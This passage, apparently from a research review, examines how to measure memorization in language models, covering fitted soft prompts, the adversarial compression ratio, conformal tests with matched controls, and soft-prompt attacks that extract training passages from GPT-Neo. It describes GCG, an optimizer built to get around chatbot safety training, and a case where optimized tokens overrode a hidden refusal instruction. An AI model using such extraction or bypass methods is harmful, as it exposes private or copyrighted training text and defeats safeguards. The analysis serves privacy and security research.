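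Reciting a fixed text is a different kind of task, because it does not require the model to process new inputs in a new way. Petrov and colleagues prove this point themselves by constructing a transformer that outputs any chosen sequence of $N$ tokens from one input vector. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, numbered from 1, the vector is

$$s = \left(\frac{y_1-1}{V}, \dots, \frac{y_N-1}{V}\right)$$

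For a vocabulary of ten and the sequence 3, 7, 1, this gives (0.2, 0.6, 0). One attention head copies the vector to the current position, and another records which position that is. The feed-forward network then picks out the entry for that position and converts it back into a token. The vector serves as a lookup table that holds all the content, so the attention pattern is the same for every text and the limit on changing it does not matter.

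Petrov and colleagues add that "Transformers do not behave like this in practice", since developers train them on real tokens. The later results with random words show that much the same effect is possible in ordinary trained models, though nobody has shown that these models use an explicit lookup table.

The limit on attention is also strict only within a single layer. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a vector that shifts the first layer's output can change what the second layer attends to, as Petrov and colleagues note. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured this effect in modern deep models and found that prefix tuning changes their attention patterns considerably. Depth also seems to help a model recover text from a fitted vector. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first layer and repaired it with brief training, they recovered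 119 tokens per vector. They recovered 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36. They also blocked attention to the vector in Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time. This damaged the reproduced text mainly when the blocked layer was one of the earliest, so most of the content probably enters there.

A soft prompt can work even when the weights contain no learned text. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of continuous functions, given a soft prompt built for each function. The prompt may have to be long or contain very large numbers, so the result does not describe what happens in Llama. But it shows that freezing a model's weights during prompt training does not by itself prove that the weights held the output.

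### Vector size as a measure of memorization

When a fitted vector reproduces a string, this proves only that the vector and the model together contain enough information to produce it. It would be evidence of memorization if encoding comparable new text required far more information than the vector could carry. For Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute limit is the vector's 65,536 raw bits, or roughly 22,000 tokens of new prose at 3 bits per token. If one vector produced a longer passage of ordinary prose word for word, the model would almost certainly be supplying part of it from memory. In practice the limit is closer to 1,500 tokens, and a 50-token suffix is far below either figure.

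One possible test for memorization is to shrink the vector until the text no longer comes out, and to treat a small minimum size as a sign that the text was memorized. In the worked example, the memorized string should survive much more shrinking than the new one. The idea is sound in principle, but the number of adjustable values is a poor guide to how many bits a vector can deliver. Tarasov and colleagues recovered 335 tokens per vector from SmolLM2-1.7B with ordinary optimization. They recovered 957 when they optimized the vector through 256 coordinates and also trained the directions of those coordinates for each text, but only about nine when they took directions trained on other books and fitted just the 256 coordinates.

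Failure to recover a passage can therefore come from the search or the choice of directions rather than from the text. With Llama 3.2 1B, for example, Sastre and Rosá recovered only one of 20 passages of about 213 tokens, while Kuratov and colleagues reached 512 tokens with different training settings and a looser criterion for success.

The measurement is also noisy. The two strings in the example differ by about 142 bits. In Kuratov and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the information gain on books is 46 bits for Pythia-160M, so a difference of that size might be visible, but it is 547 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. Tarasov and colleagues call information gain the best proxy for capacity they found, but too coarse to locate a model's limit exactly. Even a precise measurement would not distinguish memorized text from text that is easy to predict, such as a list of consecutive numbers.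 That would require a comparison with similar text from outside the training data.

A string's negative log-probability, measured in bits, gives the same information more directly than fitting a vector, and anyone with the weights can compute it in one pass. It already clearly separates the string at 7.6 bits from the string at 150 bits. Fitting an input could add something only for a text that the model has stored but does not predict from its natural prefix. The input would then have to be too small to contain the text itself. Tests that look for a prompt of ordinary tokens shorter than the string it produces are based on this reasoning.

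## When reproducing a string shows that the model memorized it

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng et al., 2024) proposes counting a training string as memorized if a prompt with fewer tokens than the string makes the model produce it exactly under greedy decoding. The prompt must consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary, but it need not make sense. In one example, the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" made the model produce the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question".

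They call the ratio of the two lengths the adversarial compression ratio, or ACR. For a model $M$ and a target string $y$,

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \arg\min_{x} |x| \ \text{ such that } M(x) = y$$

where $|\cdot|$ counts tokens, $M(x)$ is the model's greedy output for the prompt $x$, and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that works. The ratio for the Hamlet line is 3. The threshold for memorization is adjustable, but the experiments use 1.

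The argument is that a prompt shorter than the string cannot contain all of it, so the weights must hold the rest. Requiring a shorter prompt excludes prompts such as "Repeat the following sentence", since a prompt that includes the whole string is always longer than the string. It also addresses a weakness in the prefix-suffix test, which a developer can defeat without removing anything from the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed this with Llama-2-7B-chat, which refused to give famous quotes when a hidden instruction told it not to, but still produced them when a few optimized tokens were added to the request. For five quotes, the average ratio was above 4 both with and without the instruction.

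Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a procedure called MiniPrompt searches for a short one that makes the model produce the target string. It starts from five random tokens and improves them with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an optimizer developed earlier to get around chatbots' safety training. At each step, GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token, tries a batch of random single-token swaps from those lists, and keeps the swap that makes the target most probable. If the model produces the target, MiniPrompt starts again with one token fewer, and if GCG runs out of steps first, it starts again with five more. The search takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per string. It can miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

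With Pythia-1.4B, 47 of 100 famous quotes passed the test, and their average ratio was 1.17. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the Pile had a lower average, and those that passed were mostly stock text that appears many times on the web. More of the quotes passed with larger Pythia models. The controls were 100 strings of random tokens and a set of sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. None of these passed, and the paper describes the method as "robust against false positives". *Obliviate* (2025), a later paper that presents a method for removing memorized text, uses the measure to check whether a model can still recite the opening of a Harry Potter book.

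One of the paper's results casts some doubt on the claim about false positives. When ChatGPT paraphrased the 100 quotes, 11 percent of the paraphrases passed, compared with 47 percent of the originals. The paper treats this drop as evidence that the test measures exact wording. But Pythia had presumably never seen most of the paraphrases, although a few may be close enough to the originals to count as near-duplicates. The paraphrases are the paper's most informative control because they resemble famous quotes much more than news sentences or random tokens do.

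The argument from length also has a gap, because token counts are a poor measure of information. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one prompt token can convey up to $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits. Judging by the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, a token of new prose takes only about 3 bits to specify once the model has the preceding text. In principle, a prompt could therefore specify new prose five times its own length without memorization. Searches over tokens evidently fall far short of this limit, since the news sentences did not pass. How far short depends on the model and the optimizer, so a ratio of 1 has no special significance. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds, such as the ratio that an ordinary text-compression program achieves on the same string. Far fewer strings count as memorized under that threshold.

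### A quotation from after the training cutoff

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, with two quotations from athletes. One was Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which was almost certainly in the model's training data. The other was a remark Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky line, a ratio of 1.21, and a 22-token prompt for the 23-token Brunson remark, a ratio of 1.05. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing the test does not establish this, since a remark made three years after the model's release also passes.

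The Brunson prompt contains several words from the remark, including "allowed", "worst", "think" and "scenario". The Hamlet prompt also reuses words from its target, and GCG doesn't prevent this. One remedy is to count reused words as extra prompt length, which could push the Brunson remark below the threshold without affecting the Gretzky line. Cooper and colleagues mention this idea but have not tested it.

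The definition requires greedy decoding to produce the target, but the code that Schwarzschild and colleagues released uses teacher forcing and tests whether each target token ranks first. The two checks agree in exact arithmetic. But the search stops as soon as every token ranks first, often by a tiny margin, so rounding differences can change a token when the model generates the text by itself. In 16 runs, covering eight targets on each of two Llama 2 models, Cooper and colleagues found 11 prompts that the code marked as successful but that failed to reproduce the target under greedy decoding. They do not know whether the problem affected the published results.

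They therefore replaced the criterion with a requirement that the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities be at least 0.9. A prompt that just meets this threshold would produce the 23-token Brunson remark in about 9 percent of random samples ($0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$). So the remark only narrowly passed a modified version of the test. We also can't tell from a single case how often text from outside the training data would pass.

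### Matched comparison and the conformal test

To find out how often that happens, the tester has to run the same procedure on many comparable strings that the model never saw. Cooper and colleagues call this a matched comparison and illustrate it with a deliberately absurd extraction method. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, to repeat 50-token Wikipedia passages word for word. The model repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff. A tester who tried only the training passages could have reported a 70 percent extraction rate.

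The controls for the compression ratio were not matched, because random tokens and news sentences differ from famous quotes in many ways besides whether they were in the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran these controls only on Pythia models, although some of their main results are for Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5.

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a decision rule with a known error rate, which they call a conformal test. The tester first fixes the model, the decoding rule, the way to choose a prompt for each string, and a score, such as the probability of a suffix after its prefix. The candidates are the strings that the model may have memorized. The tester then collects $N$ non-member controls with the same source, format and length as the candidates. For instance, if the candidates come from Wikipedia entries that predate the model's training cutoff, the controls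 can come from later entries. The tester runs all candidates and controls through the same procedure.

Suppose there are 999 controls, and the tester is willing to accept a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 1 percent, meaning a 1 percent chance of declaring a non-member memorized. The control that sets the threshold has rank

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor = \lfloor 0.01 \times 1000 \rfloor = 10$$

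so a candidate has to beat the tenth-highest control score. A tie is not enough. The same rule can be written as a p-value for the candidate $s$:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls that score at least as high as } s\}}{N+1}$$

If a candidate scores higher than the tenth-highest control, at most nine controls can equal or exceed it, so its p-value is at most 10/1000, or 1 percent.

If the candidate was not in the training data and the tester chose it in the same way as the 999 controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 1 percent chance of ranking in the top ten, which would be a false positive. This holds for any distribution of scores. With 999 controls, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, which requires the candidate to outscore every control.

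This test handles "repeat after me" prompts without a special rule. These prompts give most of the controls the top score, so the threshold is the top score and no candidate can exceed it. The same happens with anything that raises the scores of members and non-members alike, such as predictable text, prompts that leak the target's words, or a very powerful optimizer.

The error rate applies to each candidate separately and is an average over the possible draws of controls. Anyone who tests 5,000 non-members at 1 percent should expect about 50 false alarms. A string that fails the test may still be memorized in a way that this prompt or score does not reveal. The result also depends on the controls. If some were in the training data, they can raise the threshold and make the test too strict. If they are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to memorization, the threshold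 will be too low. Some texts have no close match. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so anyone testing his Sherlock Holmes stories would have to use other mysteries as controls and report that.

### Short suffixes, long suffixes and whole books

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the model's training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They took a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens from each passage.

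| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced under greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate under greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, false positives could account for about a quarter of apparent extractions. The problem grows as the suffix gets shorter. With a single-token suffix, greedy decoding produced the correct token for 65 percent of strings in the training data and 58 percent of strings outside it. Studies that count matches of a few words without controls can therefore greatly overstate memorization.

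The lower half of the table uses the probability of the whole suffix under top-k sampling, which lets the tester choose the false-positive rate. Many 10-token stretches of Wikipedia are so predictable that a suffix must have a probability above 0.95 to indicate memorization. For a 50-token suffix, the required probability is less than one in 100,000. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers detected more memorization with long suffixes, even though the model reproduces them far less often. The fixed threshold of 0.001 from earlier work is about a hundred times stricter than necessary for these 50-token suffixes and much too lenient for the 10-token ones.

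Length matters because short pieces of prose are easy to predict. Phone numbers are also short, but the appropriate controls would be other phone numbers, which a model should rarely guess. The threshold for phone numbers could therefore be far lower than 0.95.

A manual check found training text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. Removing those 12 raised the estimate of memorization from 0.44 to 3.06 percent of members at the strictest possible false-positive rate, 0.02 percent. Cooper and colleagues point to the same kind of contamination in their reply to researchers who consider extraction unreliable evidence because models can complete text they never saw verbatim. Those researchers had not removed near-duplicates of training data from their supposedly unseen text, which included famous passages such as parts of the US Constitution.

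The conformal test cannot measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized, because overlapping passages from a single book are not independent draws from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author. They moved a 100-token window along both books and computed the probability of the second half of each window given the first. After removing passages in which the newer book quotes older text, such as the lines of Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, they used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

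| Book | Threshold | Share of text above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | $10^{-24}$ | almost none | – |

These thresholds are high for 50 tokens of new prose. A probability of $10^{-21}$ amounts to about 70 bits, or 1.4 bits per token. At 3 bits per token, a typical new passage would have a probability of about $10^{-45}$. However, each threshold depends on only the most predictable window of one control book and has no error rate. The values in the last column are more robust in this respect, and for the first three books they are not much lower.

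### Memorized text that nobody could sample

A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ may be memorized, but nobody will ever obtain it by sampling. If each attempt produces the passage with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a small probability $p$ of generating a passage on each attempt, it takes $n \approx 3/p$ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of generating it at least once. A passage with a probability of 0.001 takes about 3,000 attempts. One with a probability of $10^{-21}$ takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

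Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend calling a string "extractably memorized" only if it meets two conditions. Its score must exceed the threshold set by a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must generate it with high probability within a realistic number of queries. Text that meets only the first condition is memorized but not extractable. Lemley and Cooper (2026) make the same distinction for legal purposes in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They treat memorization as a property of the model's probability distribution and extraction as something that appears in its outputs.

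Llama 3.1 70B counts as having memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book can be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. In OLMo 2, a 50-token Wikipedia suffix that barely meets its threshold would take about 340,000 attempts to extract.

Cooper and colleagues also used a form of beam search, an alternative to random sampling that keeps many partial continuations at once and extends the most probable ones. Using roughly as much compute as 20 samples per passage, it recovered text that included 1.8 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 random attempts could not recover. Whether text counts as extractable therefore depends on the methods available, which include learned vectors.

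### Controls for learned vectors

Cooper and colleagues used prompts made of tokens, and no published study appears to have run the conformal test with a learned vector. The way to do so has to be inferred from the test's requirements.

A high compression ratio does not show memorization when a vector, rather than a text prompt, produces the string. If a vector counts as one token, Llama-3.1-8B has a ratio above 1,500 for fan fiction that was not in its training data. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes a related measure, the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to elicit a behaviour, and treats a behaviour that needs only one vector as natural to the model. This is reasonable for a behaviour that has to appear across many different inputs, but one vector is usually enough to produce a single fixed string of moderate length, whether or not the model has memorized it.

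Fitting the vector is part of the procedure, so the tester must fit a separate one to every control, using the same vector size, starting point, optimizer settings and maximum number of updates as for the candidates. If the score only records whether the string comes out, the test usually won't detect memorization. Sastre and Rosá recovered all 60 of their new passages from Llama 3.1 8B. Controls like these would all get the top score, as they would with "repeat after me" prompts, so no candidate could beat them.

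A graded score is more likely to work. The tester could stop after a small number of updates and record the string's log-probability, or use a vector too small to hold a new string of that length. Such scores are noisy, as the variation in information gain shows. The noise would make the test miss more memorized strings, but it would not raise the false-positive rate, because it affects the controls too. The fitting could also take a long time. Kuratov and colleagues needed 10 to 20 minutes per text for larger models and longer texts. At that rate, 999 controls would take roughly 170 to 330 hours on one GPU, though 50-token suffixes should take much less.

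Limiting the number of queries hardly constrains a fitted vector, because a successful one produces the string on the first attempt. But fitting the vector requires already having the string, so fitted vectors can't be used to extract unknown text from a model. At most, they can test whether the model memorized a known string.

A shared vector takes less compute to test and is closer to a real attack. The tester trains it once, on passages that are neither candidates nor controls, and then scores both groups with the vector in place. Suppose a soft prompt raises the share of suffixes reproduced exactly from 5 to 9 percent for members and from 1 to 4 percent for non-members. The extraction rate for members nearly doubles, but the gap between the groups grows only from 4 to 5 percentage points, so most of the gain comes from better prediction. A shared vector can also make memorized text extractable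 in a realistic number of attempts. If it raised a passage's probability from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, the number of attempts would fall from 300 million to 30,000, not counting the compute needed to train the vector.

The closest existing experiment concerns membership (whether a text was in the training data) rather than extraction. In *ReproMIA*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a soft prompt to raise the scores of members relative to those of non-members, where a text's score reflects how well the model predicts its hardest tokens. They report the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50 percent.

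On the WikiMIA benchmark, the soft prompt achieved an average AUC of 92 to 94 percent across six models, compared with about 65 percent for the model's ordinary prediction loss. On the MIMIR benchmark, the soft prompt's AUC was only 49 to 58 percent for every kind of text except code. For code, both the soft prompt and the ordinary loss reached 74 percent with the largest model.

Huang and colleagues attribute their success to the soft prompt amplifying traces of memorization, but the contrast between the benchmarks suggests that much of it comes from recognizing recent topics. WikiMIA's non-members are newer Wikipedia text than its members, whereas MIMIR takes both groups from the Pile. A soft prompt trained on WikiMIA can therefore learn to separate old articles from new ones by topic, which requires no memorization of particular passages.

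The Wikipedia controls that Cooper and colleagues used are also newer than their candidates. This matters less when the prompts are natural prefixes, because the researchers do not optimize them. A vector trained on both groups could learn to exploit the difference in dates. The safest controls for shared vectors are therefore texts that the developers happened to leave out of training but that come from the same source and period as the candidates.

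## One soft prompt trained on some passages and tested on others

Ozdayi and colleagues, the first to train a shared vector for extraction, ran no such controls. They trained one soft prompt on 14,000 passages from the Pile and tested it on 1,000 others, mostly with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Testing on separate passages rules out the simplest way for a vector to supply a text, which is to store that text during training.

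The soft prompt cannot contain the test suffixes, except where the training and test sets overlap. It is also the same for all 1,000 test passages, so it cannot determine which suffix the model produces. Only the prefix changes between tests, so the link between a prefix and its suffix has to come from the frozen model. Success on unseen passages is therefore much stronger evidence about the model than success on the string used to train the prompt.

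This setup assumes an attacker who has white-box access to the model and already has thousands of passages from its training data. The attacker tries to complete other training passages, knowing only how each one begins.

### Training on the whole passage or only the suffix

The vectors of the soft prompt started out as the embeddings of random words. Training took 15 passes over the 14,000 passages, or a little under an hour on eight GPUs. Ozdayi and colleagues compared two losses. If $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ is the prefix and $x_{51}, \dots, x_{100}$ the suffix, they are

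$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}}(v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{100} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}; v), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{suffix}}(v) = -\sum_{t=51}^{100} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}; v)$$

Soft prompts trained with either loss beat plain prompting at every length tried, and the suffix-only loss gave the best results. This is probably because the attacker supplies the prefix, so making its tokens more probable doesn't help, yet those tokens probably account for most of the whole-passage loss. A passage usually starts in the middle of a document, and the model sees none of the text before it, so its predictions of the opening words are poor, whereas it may predict the suffix of a memorized passage almost perfectly. If the loss were 3 bits per token over a 50-token prefix and half a bit per token over a 50-token suffix, the prefix would account for 150 of the 175 bits, and training would mostly improve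 predictions of the prefix. Ozdayi and colleagues did not test this explanation and acknowledge that they did not analyse the trained vectors.

### Results for two GPT-Neo models

All further experiments used the suffix-only loss. The table shows exact extraction rates for 50-token suffixes.

| | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix alone, greedy decoding | 16.9% | 45.0% |
| With a soft prompt of 100 vectors, greedy decoding | 25.8% | 54.3% |
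| Best result with a soft prompt and beam search | 28.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-2 of similar size, prefix alone | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The soft prompt added about nine percentage points for both models. Ozdayi and colleagues repeated every experiment with five random splits, and the larger model's baseline had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so the gain is too large to be noise. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen ran many models without a soft prompt on 1,000 other passages from the same source. GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 45.6 percent of them and GPT-Neo 2.7B completed 56.3 percent. That difference is 10.7 points, so the soft prompt helped almost as much as doubling the size of the model.

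Longer soft prompts gave higher rates up to about 100 vectors, after which the gains levelled off. Overfitting does not seem to be the cause, because the loss on the test passages never rose during training.

Extraction rates fall roughly exponentially as the suffix gets longer, since every token has to be right, but the gain from the soft prompt grows. For the larger model, it was 5.3 points with a 5-token suffix and 9.3 points with a 50-token suffix. Small improvements at each token add up over a long suffix. If every token were equally likely to be wrong, the 50-token success rates of 45 percent without the soft prompt and 54.3 percent with it would mean error rates of 1.6 and 1.2 percent per token. Under this simplified assumption, the soft prompt has to prevent only about one error in four.

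Beam search helps for a similar reason, because it can keep the right continuation as a candidate when one of its tokens ranks second. Most of the improvement came with the first five beams. The record of 61.4 percent used 20 beams and a soft prompt of 150 vectors. But beam search also works without a soft prompt. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) raised the same model's rate from 37.0 to 50.6 percent by going from one beam to two, and to 51.3 percent with five. They started below 45 percent probably because their baseline samples from the ten most likely tokens instead of decoding greedily. Going by their figures, the soft prompt accounts for about ten of the sixteen points between 45.0 and 61.4 percent, and beam search for the rest.

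### How the benchmark chose its passages

The baseline of 45 percent is high for a model with only 1.3 billion parameters because of how the test passages were picked. They come from the Language Model Extraction Benchmark, which researchers at Google and elsewhere built for a contest. Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022) describes the benchmark's 20,000 passages as "somewhat easy-to-extract". The organisers kept a passage only if some length of prefix, possibly more than 50 tokens, made the model produce the suffix exactly. They also required the Pile to contain only one continuation of each 50-token prefix, so that each prefix has a single correct suffix.

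Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that the organisers started with 150-token sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 100 tokens and kept the sequence if greedy decoding produced the last 50. Then they removed the first 50 tokens, so contestants had only half the context that the model had been given.

Yu and colleagues contradict part of this account, writing that every passage appears only once in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) says the same. Both groups may have misread the rule about continuations. A licence notice copied into 500 files can have a single continuation and still occur 500 times. The account with duplicates also fits better with Carlini and colleagues' finding that models of this size rarely memorize text that appears only once.

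The 45 percent is therefore the share of passages that the model completes from 50 tokens, among heavily copied passages that it is already known to complete from more. When Carlini and colleagues drew passages uniformly from the Pile, the six-billion-parameter model completed only 7 percent of them, even with 950 tokens of context. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on the Pile, completed 2 percent, so some of the 7 percent was guessable. *Ethicist* (2023), a later soft-prompt attack on the same benchmark, also warns that rates there may be higher than for randomly chosen prefixes. The additional nine percent that the soft prompt recovered is likewise a share of the benchmark, and could be a minute fraction of the Pile.

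### Why a short prefix leaves the most to gain

Plain prompting works better with longer prefixes, and Ozdayi and colleagues found that the soft prompt's advantage shrinks as the prefix grows. They conclude that the attack is most useful to someone who knows little of the passage.

The selection rule makes this narrowing almost inevitable for the 1.3B model. Once the prefix is as long as the one the organisers used to choose the passages, plain greedy decoding should succeed nearly every time, leaving little room for a soft prompt to improve on it. But the gap also narrowed for the 125M model, which the organisers did not use for selection, so the selection rule cannot be the whole explanation.

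A longer prefix gives the model more information about both the particular passage and the kind of document it comes from. A soft prompt that is the same for every passage can help only with the kind of document. For example, if the prefix is 50 tokens from the middle of a licence notice, the model may assign substantial probability to both the standard wording and an adapted version. A soft prompt trained on thousands of heavily copied passages could make the standard wording more likely. Another 50 tokens of the real notice would do the same, making the soft prompt redundant. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

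Part of the gain may not come from what the soft prompt learned. Putting 100 vectors in front of a passage moves it away from the start of the input, which is closer to how GPT-Neo would mostly have seen such passages during training, in the middle of a long stretch of text. Yu and colleagues treat the mismatch with training as a separate source of errors and try to reduce it by adjusting the context and the positions. Ozdayi and colleagues could have checked for this effect by testing the random vectors they started from, but they report no run with an untrained soft prompt.

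### Where the extra nine points could come from

Apart from the effect of position, there are three main possible explanations for better results on the test passages. The soft prompt may make it easier to get stored passages out of the model. It may make the model better at predicting this kind of text, whether stored or not. Or it may encode some of the text itself, if the training and test passages share wording.

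The selection rule makes the extraction rates hard to generalize, but it ensures that GPT-Neo 1.3B had already produced every test suffix without a soft prompt, given a longer prefix, so the vectors did not have to supply the text. Most of the suffixes are not simply predictable either, since GPT-2 completed only 1.9 percent of them. GPT-2 predicts Pile text much worse in general and will have missed some suffixes that a better model could guess, but that can hardly account for the whole difference between 1.9 and 45 percent.

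For their contest entry, *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (2023), the same three researchers generated 100 continuations of each prefix with ordinary decoding methods and no learned vector. The correct suffix was among them for 67 percent of 1,000 test prefixes. The model can therefore often generate the right suffix even when greedy decoding misses it. The whole nine-point gain could come from a soft prompt that makes greedy decoding produce some of the suffixes the model could already generate this way. It would be easy to check whether the newly recovered passages are mostly of this kind, but Ozdayi and colleagues did not analyse the recovered text.

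The case for memorization is weaker for the 125M model. The organisers used the larger model to choose the passages, so the smaller one may never have memorized many of them, and more of its 8.9-point gain could come from better prediction.

A soft prompt may extract a stored passage simply by improving the model's predictions. All 14,000 training passages are heavily copied text, and a soft prompt can learn patterns common in it, such as the layout of code or the phrasing of legal notices. If the model gives two words similar probabilities at the 37th token and the soft prompt favours the more typical one, the rest of a stored passage may follow. The text still comes from the weights, but the same soft prompt would also improve predictions for text the model had never seen. So an investigator who used it on passages not known to be memorized could not treat every success as a sign of memorization.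 On the benchmark, the evidence that the passages were memorized comes mainly from how they were selected, not from the soft prompt.

A more basic worry is that the training and test passages may overlap. Ozdayi and colleagues split the passages at random, and the benchmark's rules allow two different prefixes to have the same suffix. *CoSPED* (Yang, Fok and Thing, 2025) illustrates extraction with a notice that a program "is distributed in the hope that it will be useful". The notice comes from a common open-source licence, and thousands of projects use it with only the program's name changed. If some versions were in the training set and others in the test set, the soft prompt could have stored part of the notice.

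The soft prompt has room for a few dozen stock notices but not for the 14,000 separate training passages. Kuratov and colleagues measured roughly 800 bits per vector for Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size. At that rate, 100 vectors would carry about 80,000 bits, or fewer than six per training passage, while a new 50-token passage needs about 150. The levelling-off at 100 vectors is mild evidence against storage, since a longer soft prompt should hold more text. The steady test loss is not evidence against it, because storing wording that the training and test passages share would lower the loss on both.

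Indirect evidence suggests that the benchmark contains a lot of stock wording. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also tested Pythia models trained on a copy of the Pile with duplicate files removed. At 6.9 billion parameters, the ordinary model completed 72.8 percent of the suffixes and the deduplicated model completed 71.8 percent. One explanation they offer for the small difference is that removing duplicate files does not remove a licence notice that appears at the top of many different files.

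### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The appendices to the Ozdayi paper contain results for partial matches, training details and ideas for future work, but no test of the trained soft prompt on text from outside the training data. The GPT-2 figures come from plain prompting. Ozdayi and colleagues did check whether their defence, a soft prompt that suppresses memorized text, damaged the model. For this check, they used 1,000 sequences from a part of the Pile that the developers had held out of training. They could have run the attack on the same sequences.

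In such a test, a better measure than exact matches is how much the soft prompt raises the log-probability of a held-out suffix, compared with its effect on a suffix from the training data. Models almost never reproduce 50 tokens of unseen text, as the Wikipedia controls of Cooper and colleagues showed, so with 1,000 sequences the number of exact matches would probably be zero with or without the soft prompt. The held-out text would also need checking for copies of training text, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* warns are hard to rule out in large web collections.

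GPT-2 uses the same tokens as GPT-Neo, so a researcher could also test the explanations by training a new soft prompt for GPT-2 on the same 14,000 passages. If GPT-2's extraction rate rose by several points, the soft prompt would have some effect that does not depend on the model having memorized the Pile. The table shows the result expected under each explanation if it alone accounts for the gain.

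| Experiment | Easier access to stored text | Better prediction of this kind of text | Text shared across the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove test passages that overlap with training passages | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Use the soft prompt on held-out Pile text with no overlap | Little change | Probabilities rise | Little change |
| Train a soft prompt for GPT-2 on the same passages | Little gain | Some gain | Some gain |

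None of the comparisons is perfect. Held-out passages cannot match the benchmark's exactly, because the organisers required each benchmark passage to appear at least five times in the training data. GPT-2 was trained on less of some kinds of text found in the Pile, so it might gain less from a soft prompt even if better prediction fully explained the gains.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses 1,000 passages from this benchmark. It estimates how likely a suffix is in general by measuring its probability after 5,000 randomly chosen sequences. One could also repeat that measurement with the soft prompt in place to check whether the vectors make stock wording more likely regardless of the prefix.

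Removing overlaps is the easiest of these experiments, since it requires only searching 15,000 short passages and recounting the existing results. It would also help assess later attacks, because the *Ethicist* experiments split the same benchmark at random too.

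## More elaborate soft prompts and prefix tuning

Three later attacks used the same benchmark and reached between 62.8 and 65.2 percent on GPT-Neo 1.3B, compared with 54.3 percent for Ozdayi and colleagues' soft prompt with greedy decoding. A fourth study used learned vectors to recover single fields from emails. All four leave the target model frozen, but one adds a second network with millions of trained parameters, which again raises the question of whether the text comes from the target model or from what was trained to extract it.

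### A loss that concentrates on the hardest tokens

*Ethicist*, by Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023), targets the single improbable token that can prevent a model from reproducing a whole suffix. A 50-token suffix with a total probability of about 12 percent might consist of 49 tokens at 99 percent and one at 20 percent, or of 50 tokens at about 96 percent each. Unrestricted sampling produces both equally often. Greedy decoding always produces the second, but it misses the first if another token is more probable than the 20 percent token at that position. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$, can also exclude the 20 percent token.

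The paper therefore adds a "smoothing" term to the suffix-only loss. If $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th suffix token given the soft prompt, the prefix and the earlier suffix tokens, the loss is

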